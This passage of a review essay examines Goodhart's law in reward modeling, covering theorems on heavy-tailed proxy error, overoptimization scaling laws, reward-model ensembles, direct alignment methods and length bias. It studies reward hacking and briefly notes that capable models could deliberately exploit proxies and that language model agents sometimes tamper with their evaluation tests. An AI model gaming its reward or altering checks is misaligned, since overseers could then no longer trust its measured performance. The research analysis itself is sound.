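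If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the opposite happens, and V grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero. The best penalized model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Since X is independent of V, the e^(X/β) term has no effect on the distribution of V, and the e^(V/β) term favours high V.

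The theorems about heavy tails show that bad models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which leaves room for V to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target, as some developers have done. In their toy model, a system can vary the general quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. To make its hacks more extreme without increasing the KL divergence, it has to hack less often or lower the quality of its answers. Once the reward is large, lowering quality reduces the reward much less than hacking less often does.

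They show in two experiments that the effect can occur. In the first, they drew V and X from known distributions and applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. V had twice the standard deviation of X in all but the most extreme setting, so U was initially a good proxy for V, with a correlation of about 0.89. With normal error, V rose throughout. With log-normal or Student t errors, V rose and then fell, usually peaking between n = 100 and n = 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose significantly.

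In the second experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, against a reward model plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". They held the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual, but later its text filled up with them and the reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues added the heavy tail themselves, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure. The experiment shows that training can produce the strategy described in the theorem, but that strategy may not be available with real reward models.

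### The tails of real reward models

To find out, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model.

| Reward model | Texts | Distribution of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random | Roughly normal |
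| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random | Heavier than normal; unclear whether heavy-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 generated | Roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side |

The generated texts are the more relevant ones, since developers start training from a model that writes sensibly. By that standard, Starling looks light-tailed.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. A model that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting among Llama's ordinary answers raises average reward far more for the same KL divergence.

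This is decent but limited evidence that these two models do not have the dangerous, heavy-tailed kind of error. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured U rather than the error X, because nobody knows V for these texts. A light-tailed U usually means a light-tailed X, although two heavy-tailed variables can cancel out. Both models are also small by current standards.

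If reward models have light-tailed error, as these tests suggest, then independent error cannot explain why V fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error was not independent of the goal, since answers that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people actively dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. If their preferred explanation is right, regressional Goodhart did not cause the fall in V.

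### Sorting by outcome

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that tails are decisive. Thomas and Kwa started from the regressional category, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang did not, so the category is evidently not needed to reach this result. Their paper mentions the taxonomy only as related work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang believed they were the first to prove the link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error, so they presumably did not know of Thomas and Kwa's posts. A footnote says that the paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because of a passage that mentioned YouTube, so some of the work is probably older than the paper's date.

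El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the top fraction α of cases by U and calculate the correlation between U and V among them. In weak Goodhart, this correlation is close to zero, so further optimization is useless. In strong Goodhart it is negative, so further optimization does harm. They mostly assume independence and vary the tails:

- If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, expected V rises and then levels off. Beyond that point the correlation is exactly zero.
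- If both are normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- If V is uniform and the error follows a power law, expected V rises, then drops sharply and returns to its unoptimized average. The correlation becomes negative along the way.
- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. The correlation goes to 1 if V has the heavier tail and turns negative if the error does.

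The negative correlation arises because a power-law error that must reach some minimum exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that minimum. For one such distribution, errors of at least 10 exceed 10 by an average of 5, while errors of at least 9 exceed 9 by an average of 4.5. A case with lower V needs a larger error to clear a high threshold, so among the cases that clear it, those with lower V get higher scores on average.

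They draw a practical rule from this. If U and V have correlation ρ before selection, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Under this rule, one could select about the top half with a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% with 0.99, while selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. These figures are alarming because few real proxies have a correlation near 0.99. But the rule comes from cases where V has an upper limit. In their example with two power laws, following the rule would mean stopping at about one case in 256, whereas the correlation turned negative only at about one in four million.

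They could not solve the case of log-normal error with a uniform V, but their numerical calculations suggest that V rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers this case and implies that V eventually returns to its average, so any second rise must be temporary.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, divide the outcomes into four:

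| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Expected V under extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The definition of "strong" changed between the two papers. A uniform goal with independent power-law error counted as strong in 2024 because the correlation turned negative. It counts as weak in 2025 because V returns to its average, not its minimum. Independent error can never count as strong under the 2025 definition because it cannot push V below its average.

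Unlike Garrabrant's typology, which sorts failures by cause, this one sorts them by outcome. Regressional error can be benign or weak depending on the tail of its distribution, and an extremal failure could also be either. A designer who knows that the outcome will be weak can therefore tell how much is at stake, but not what to fix.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also sorts errors by their effects. It points out that adding a constant to every score makes the proxy wrong everywhere but does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It reports four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues identified in 2025 for methods such as best-of-n: V can improve steadily, improve and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

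*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines how a model learns during training. A bad answer that scores higher than the best answer can lead to reward hacking. A bad answer with a mediocre score can also do harm by stalling training near it for a long time. Theoretical models that describe only the end result of selection don't capture this second problem.

### Errors that depend on the goal

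The weakest assumption in these proofs is that the noise is independent of V. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post called it implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar circumstances can fail in others. A smiling face is usually a sign of a happy person, but not in a world where artificial faces far outnumber people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but not one that is superhumanly manipulative. Neither failure resembles random noise that is unrelated to V.

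Thomas and Kwa had already said that they expected complicated plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate, so the spread of V and the spread of X would grow together. They mentioned formal proofs as an exception, because a proof may be very hard to find but easy to check.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence in two specific cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, and V has the larger variance. Expected V then still grows in proportion to U. In the earlier example, where Var(V) is 1, Var(X) is 0.25 and the score is 4, expected V is 3.2 if c is zero, about 2.9 if c is 0.25, and 4 if c is −0.25. A negative covariance raises expected V because the proxy then tends to be too low for the best cases. The outcome is benign because expected V keeps growing, even though the correlation among top scorers goes to zero whatever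 c is.

In the second case, V is exponential with mean 1, and X follows a power law but tends to be largest when V is smallest. Selecting for high U drives the average V towards zero, its minimum, whereas an independent error with the same distribution would have brought it back to 1. A lighter tail for X lowers the average further, because a given size of error then implies a lower V. With one choice of tail, the average V among cases with U above 10 is roughly 1/100, and with a lighter tail it is roughly 1/1,000.

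The paper's subtitle calls the formalization "independence-free", which is true of the definitions but somewhat overstates the generality of the results. The paper analyses two kinds of dependence and leaves heavy-tailed goals open. Its abstract also says that dependence does not change the effect when V and X are both light-tailed, but the paper proves this only for jointly normal variables.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the broader statement. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. This proxy is unbiased, light-tailed, and perfectly accurate for the best cases. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary cases with large errors, because those are more common than cases where V is very high. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected V as the score rises as 0. It should be 1, since cases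 near the top of the ordinary range need the smallest errors to score highly. With either limit, V stops improving, although it would have grown without limit if the error had been equally noisy everywhere.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. In their example, V is never positive, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V. Only the tail of the error distribution changes, becoming slightly heavier as V becomes more negative. Under extreme selection, the largest errors come from where the tail is heaviest, so expected V goes to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at every value of V would not reveal the problem.

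They also simulated a simple recommender system whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, U and V had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest U had a V of 986, while the highest V of any version was 56,539. The simulation isn't compelling evidence about real recommenders, and they don't treat it as such, but it shows how a plausible mistake about users can produce a dependent error.

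When the error depends on V in these ways, the failure is probably no longer regressional. The reviewer's example of artificial faces is a standard case of extremal Goodhart. In this model, the error is independent of V in regressional Goodhart but not in extremal Goodhart, so proofs that drop the independence assumption are no longer about the regressional category.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply the results about tails to general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down what developers want from such a system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or find in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

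The argument about ignorance is sound, but the conclusion about the default goes further than the theorems support. The theorems cover only a few chosen families of distributions, and the few measurements available suggest light tails. Maier and colleagues also treat the relative thickness of the tails as the main factor in the outcome. The counterexample with variance 4 shows that a proxy can be unsafe even when its error is light-tailed, so dependence deserves at least as much attention.

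*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues for a limit without using tails. It measures, in bits, how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe unless that number is astronomical. But for any amount of information, some proxy does better than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Like many geometric and information-based accounts, the paper shifts the question from the quality of the proxy to the strength of the optimizer.

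### How benign the regressional kind is

When the error is heavy-tailed, the case with the highest U is not the best choice, contrary to the reason Garrabrant gave for calling regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four kinds. Suppose V is standard normal and the error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail. Expected V is then about 1.0 for a case that scores 3, about 0.4 for one that scores 10, and only 0.04 for one that scores 100. Picking the highest score from a large enough pool therefore loses nearly all the gain in V that mild selection would have produced.

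A narrower version of the claim is still true. Selecting on a proxy with independent error cannot make the average outcome worse than not selecting at all, however heavy the error's tail. This kind of Goodhart's law is therefore much milder than the other three, which can do real damage. The result is less reassuring if the selection took a lot of resources, or if the starting point was unsafe, as with an untrained language model that developers are relying on feedback to make safe.

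The Bayes estimate from *Embedded Agency* also still works, and is higher for the case that scores 3 than for the one that scores 100. But someone who wrongly assumes a normal error would calculate that expected V always rises with U and choose the case that scores 100. The estimate requires knowing the tail, the part of a distribution that is hardest to learn from ordinary data.

A simpler precaution is to cap the reward. If every score above 3 counts as 3, a system gains nothing by seeking a score of 100. A reward from a program that only passes or fails an answer is already capped, so the theorems about unlimited rewards do not apply to it, though an agent may still find a way to pass without doing the task. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself misstate the goal. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for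 the very large gains and losses that determine whether it makes money.

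## Experiments on overoptimized reward models

Proofs about noisy proxies assume something about the error, and researchers have to check that assumption against real reward models. To do so, they must measure V at many levels of optimization, which is very expensive if people have to judge the answers. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. They also discuss their results under each of the four categories, so theirs is the main experiment for judging whether the categories are useful.

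### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, which they call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to make language models follow instructions. Its score is V by definition in this experiment. A language model generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

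They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and recorded both U and V. They shifted the scores to average zero for the starting model, and scaled V to have a variance of 1.

One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" For a proxy with 12 million parameters, these are some of the answers with the highest U among n samples:

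| n | Chosen answer | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Averages over many prompts are much smoother than this. The example also shows a limit of the method: the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, and most people would not. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also differ from what people really want, and that their experiment can't detect this difference.

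### Two fitted laws

They found that V depends in a regular way on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

V = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

V = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty. In the best-of-n law, α is how fast V rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. The derivative is α − 2βd, so V peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location.)

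If α is 1 and β is 0.25, V peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and V falls to 0.75. With about 24 million, d is 4 and V is back to 0.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). V returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas for best-of-n it does so at twice its own peak distance, so under reinforcement learning V falls more gradually relative to its rise.

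Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted and extrapolated best. This would normally be a reason for suspicion, but they settled on the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They tested the reinforcement learning law only after seeing all the data, by checking that a curve fitted to the early part of a run extrapolates to the later part. That law also can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

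They found no satisfactory formula for U. It looks roughly proportional to d, but a straight line extrapolates poorly.

The constants change smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fits every size, and only β changes. More training data also helps, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a large difference to V, but repeating the same comparisons four times made none.

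A larger language model did not overoptimize more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest V at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between U and V. Adding a KL penalty did not improve V at a given KL divergence, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

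KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence for the same change in V, partly because a model can drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting U or V. The methods look more alike when compared at equal U. Reinforcement learning has the larger gap between U and V at first, but later reaches a higher peak in V.

### Reading the laws through the categories

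If the error is independent and normal, expected V is a fixed fraction of U. Since U grows roughly in proportion to d, V should too under regressional Goodhart, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the slope of U and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

They attribute the fall in V, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. Optimization makes the answers less like the proxy's training data, so the proxy scores them less reliably. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization keeps lengthening the answers even after longer answers stop being better. β shrinks as proxies get larger, which on this interpretation means larger proxies are more robust.

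Gao et al. describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, again using length as their example. Informative answers are better and also tend to be longer, so the proxy may learn to reward length. Optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative. They expect the effect on their curves to look much like that of regressional Goodhart.

Gao et al. did not expect adversarial Goodhart in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that more capable models might do so and that their scaling laws might then break down. This concern is more pressing now that language model agents sometimes tamper with the tests used to evaluate them.

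The curves and the fitted constants are measurements, but assigning α to one category and β to another is an interpretation, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

If causal and regressional effects look the same, the shortfall in α can't be evidence for one over the other. The fact that α stays constant in reinforcement learning as proxies get larger is also odd. Larger proxies agree better with the gold model, so they should have less regressional error and a higher α. Either their regressional error isn't lower, or α is not a clean measure of it.

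The reading of β is more plausible, but heavy-tailed independent error could also make V rise and then fall, though never below its starting value. Under both laws, V eventually falls below that value. If a measurement that far out confirmed this, it would rule out heavy-tailed independent error as the explanation.

Their account of causal Goodhart also differs from the original, in which best-of-n sampling cannot cause this effect. If informative answers are naturally longer, then picking the longest of a thousand ordinary answers will still tend to pick an informative one. The correlation fails when training teaches a model to write longer answers. Any causal effect should therefore appear only in reinforcement learning. The comparison at equal U is mixed evidence for this, since the larger initial gap in reinforcement learning fits the prediction but its higher peak does not.

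### How one could separate the categories

Experiments that isolate at least the first three categories are fairly easy to design with a gold model that can score any text immediately.

One can predict regressional Goodhart's effect on α before optimizing anything, by measuring the correlation ρ between U and V on ordinary answers. If a score is normally distributed, the best of n draws lies about 1.3d standard deviations above the average, for any n from 2 to 60,000. If U and V are jointly normal, and V has a variance of 1 among answers to the same prompt, then expected V is about 1.3ρd, so regressional Goodhart alone would make α about 1.3ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, α should be 0.78. If the fitted value were 0.5, something other than regressional Goodhart would have to explain the difference of 0.28.

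To test for extremal Goodhart, one can train a second proxy on the same number of comparisons, using answers from a model that has already been optimized. If V fell because the first proxy was scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, the fall should mostly disappear with the second proxy. More data of the original kind would not have the same effect.

Testing for causal Goodhart requires editing the answers. An experimenter can pad answers with sentences that add nothing and check whether the proxy reward U rises while the true value V stays the same. The experimenter can then compare the result with the effect of selecting naturally long answers from the unedited ones.

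Adversarial Goodhart is the hardest category to isolate because it requires a model with its own goal. One could train a model to pursue a harmless hidden goal W, make two copies, and tell only one how its answers will be scored. If only that copy finds answers that score highly on both W and the proxy U, it is exploiting its knowledge of the proxy.

### Retraining the reward model

The categories do produce one prediction in Gao and colleagues' paper. Developers often retrain the reward model on fresh human judgements during training, and the reinforcement learning law suggests how much this should help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β are the same in every round and the distances add up, each round raises V by (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Multiplying by k gives

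V = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. If β is 0.1 and d is 10, four rounds add about 1.4 compared with one round over the same distance. The α term doesn't change, so under Gao and colleagues' interpretation, retraining reduces extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

The formula gives a very optimistic estimate, implying that k rounds can raise the peak in V to k times its original height, at k times the distance. This is because many short rounds all stay near the start of the curve, where V rises fastest and where Gao and colleagues say their law fails. They expect the formula to hold only up to some maximum k. A law with the best-of-n shape would instead give an extra βd²(1 − 1/k), which levels off as k grows.

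Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining with a similar set-up. A 7-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the human judges, the proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. They ran four rounds and varied three choices:

- **Data.** A round's reward model can learn from the newest comparisons only, from all the comparisons so far, or from a sample of them.
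- **Reward.** The language model can train against the newest reward model or some combination of all of them.
- **Starting point.** Each round can begin from the original language model, from the latest one, or from something in between.

Pooling all the data and restarting from the original model each round worked best. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Combining reward models helped the larger proxies more than the smaller ones, which improved little.

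The formula with the βd log k term remains untested, because Wolf and colleagues did not fit the term and their experiment doesn't match its assumptions. Their best method starts over each round, so distances don't accumulate across rounds. Continuing from the latest model is closer to the derivation, and it did worst. After the model overoptimized in the second round, it never recovered, and its average V stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. But the derivation divides a fixed distance into short steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for a full 6,000 steps in every round, so each round could go well past its own peak. The result is still a practical reason not to continue from an overoptimized model.

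They did, however, come close to running the experiment that would isolate extremal Goodhart. In one variation, each reward model learned only from comparisons of the previous round's answers, so the fourth round's reward model had no more data than the first's. The language model also started from the same place in each round. V collapsed below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but stayed positive in the fourth. The quantity of data can't explain this difference, but its source can, because the later reward model had seen answers from an optimized model.

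This is the best evidence that Gao and colleagues were right to call the fall in V extremal. It is limited, because this variation had only four runs and most others had eight. Pooling did better still, so quantity matters too. Wolf and colleagues don't draw this conclusion or cite the taxonomy. They explain the collapse in standard machine learning terms, saying that the reward model is scoring answers from outside its training distribution.

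### Ensembles of reward models

Later experimenters mostly used Gao and colleagues' methods without the categories. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up with open models. They reversed a quarter of the labels to make it more realistic, since human judges often disagree. They trained five proxies instead of one, differing only in their random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways.

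Suppose that four of the five proxies give an answer a score of 1, and the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, which is 1. Uncertainty-weighted optimization multiplies the variance by a weight and subtracts the result from the mean. The variance here is 4, so with a weight of 0.5 the score is 0. If all five proxies give a second answer 1.5, the first answer scores higher under the mean, but the second scores higher under the other two methods.

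In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious method overoptimized. With noisy labels, the mean did, but all three methods still ended with a V up to about 75% higher than a single proxy achieved. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced V.

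Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human judgements in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. After outputs were optimized against one reward model, the others scored them differently, especially those with a different pretraining seed.

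Ensembles that combined different pretraining seeds were the most robust. On a summarization task, each method selected the best of 64 answers, and another reward model compared that answer with the original model's. The selected answer won 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Yet some failures persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. All the reward models in an ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so combining the models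 did not prevent them.

Their explanation is that reward models trained on the same data tend to err in the same direction on inputs far from that data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation, in which training on an ensemble's average score approaches training on the reward its members share as the ensemble grows. This shared reward is the true reward if the members' errors cancel out, but a biased one if the members have a common bias.

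The taxonomy could have predicted some of this, though neither ensemble paper cites it. Averaging should remove independent noise, which is regressional error, and leave any extremal error that all the reward models make in unusual cases. But reward models also disagree in unusual cases, and a cautious ensemble does help there. Whether an ensemble helps depends on whether its members share an error, and both regressional and extremal errors can be shared or not. Eisenstein and colleagues used the existing concept of underspecification, which means that the training data don't determine how a model will behave elsewhere. This led them directly to vary the pretraining seed.

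### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, do not use a separate reward model. They train the language model to increase the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the starting model. One might expect this to prevent overoptimization, because there is no separate proxy to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They used three of these algorithms to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and measured V as how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human one. V rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With weak limits on KL divergence, V often peaked after a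 quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. This suggests that the two laws are hard to tell apart over a limited range, and that theoretical conclusions should not rely much on the particular formula. The βd log k prediction does depend on the choice of formula.

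Rafailov and colleagues trace the failure to the training objective, which has too many solutions. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one judgement that A is better than B and one that B is better than A. A model that always gives C, which no one has judged, satisfies the objective as well as one that gives A and B half the time each. In a small artificial example, all three methods shifted probability to sequences absent from the data.

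This looks like extremal Goodhart, but Rafailov and colleagues don't call it that. They open with Goodhart's law in Strathern's wording. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant once, together with Krakovna and Kumar, for the idea that overfitting is a kind of overoptimization.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

If V peaks at some number of samples, the obvious remedy is to stop best-of-n there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding that number. It needs a set of answers scored on both U and V, where the V scores might come from a better but slower judge, and solves for the n at which drawing more samples no longer raises expected V. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks a sample at random but favours those with higher U.

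The method relies on a theorem that expected V has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded true reward. The theorem can't be true in general. Suppose V is 1 for answers that rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles on U or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Expected V is about 0.61 with three samples, 0.05 with 45 and 0.63 with a thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. It behaves similarly in the case of log-normal error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated. The error in the proof is that it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

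The theorem does hold if average V rises and then falls only once as U increases, which may well be the usual case. Someone using HedgeTune should check a range of n instead of trusting the first solution.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made U equal to V except among the highest-scoring answers, where V fell as U rose. Even when U and V disagreed only in the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more V than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also tested the method on proxies trained as in Coste and colleagues' experiment. Tuning found the peak in cases where V rose and then fell, but the best choice was not to optimize when the proxy was misleading from the start.

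Khalaf and colleagues explain the failure as a winner's curse. In an auction where bidders estimate an item's value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much. This is regressional Goodhart. It explains why U overstates V but, if the errors are normally distributed, not why V falls. In their artificial test, V falls because they reverse the relation between U and V at the highest values of U, which is extremal Goodhart by change of regime. The categories would have been useful here because they separate two problems that the auction analogy combines. But Khalaf and colleagues don't cite them, and HedgeTune works the same way whichever problem is present.

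### Length bias and causal reward models

Gao and colleagues used length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart, and it is also one of the most common sources of failure in real reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found a strong correlation between score and length.

Later researchers have tried to remove the effect with ideas from causal inference. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start with a diagram in which both the true reward and an irrelevant factor Z, such as length, influence people's judgements. This is essentially Krakovna and Kumar's diagram for causal Goodhart. Wang and colleagues took their approach from earlier work on counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a prediction stay the same if Z were different and nothing else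 changed. A reward model that meets this requirement gives no credit for length itself.

Testing directly whether a reward model's scores are invariant to length would require the same answer at two different lengths, which is hard to produce. Wang and colleagues instead sort answers into groups by length and penalize the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. They also tested the method against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, using data they built so that 80% of the preferred answers began with "Yes, you are right." They report that the method reduced length bias, sycophancy, and two other biases.

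Equal scores across groups are necessary for invariance but do not guarantee it. A reward model that raises scores for padding in stories and lowers them for padding in proofs could give long and short answers the same scores overall. The penalty can also discard part of V by forcing the groups to match. If longer answers are more informative on average, a good reward model should score them higher on average.

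Earlier corrections for length bias often assumed that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) allow for a curved relationship in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They train an ordinary reward model, fit a small second model to the curve relating its scores to length, and use that curve to separate length from the reward.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that should not. On mathematical reasoning, the model's average score hardly varied with length (the standard deviation across groups was 0.03). This shows that the proxy U no longer depends much on length, but this result alone doesn't show that the true goal V improved.

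Researchers arrived at these methods by studying spurious correlations, and the causal category would have led them to similar ones. The remedy depends on which of Gao and colleagues' two explanations is correct. In the extremal version, length is a useful sign of quality up to a point, so a reward model should keep rewarding it up to that point. In the causal version, length only accompanies quality, so the model should not reward it at all. The padding experiment could distinguish these explanations, ideally using answers of several lengths.

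Penalizing length alone is unlikely to prevent overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimization, the model still overoptimized, possibly more than without the penalty.

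## Research on the same failures that used other concepts

Other researchers have studied proxy failure without relying on the four categories, so their work can help show how useful the categories are. The categories were evidently not needed where these researchers reached similar results, but might have helped where they treated different problems as one. Most of this work concerns agents in simulated environments, where researchers choose V themselves and can measure it exactly.

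### Proxies that leave something out

Designers often care about several things but can measure only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources in the model are limited, so a system eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. V is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy U is the sum of the first two. If the first two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, V is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the first pair, V rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But U keeps rising until the first two attributes are at about 7.1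 and the others are at zero, and by then V has fallen to 14.1.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which such losses have no limit. The first is that, for any level of V, the feasible states where V is at least that high form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. This condition usually holds if each attribute adds less value, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there already is. It fails if people can trade two attributes one for one forever without losing anything. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing any proxy that omits this attribute and increases with every attribute it includes eventually pushes V below any given level.

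The recommender doesn't quite meet these conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. In the example, lowering diversity below zero makes its square larger, which uses resources, so the system stops at zero and V ends at 14.1.

They also prove that two remedies can work. If the system can hold the omitted attributes fixed, any gain in U is also a gain in V. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires. This requires a system that wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.

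Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the 2018 paper for its four mechanisms but don't use them. Krakovna and Kumar would probably call this failure extremal, like the robot and the vase, because the proxy omits something that matters. But in the model, competition for resources is enough to cause the failure, even without a correlation between U and V that later breaks down. The original categories include such competition only in the adversarial case.

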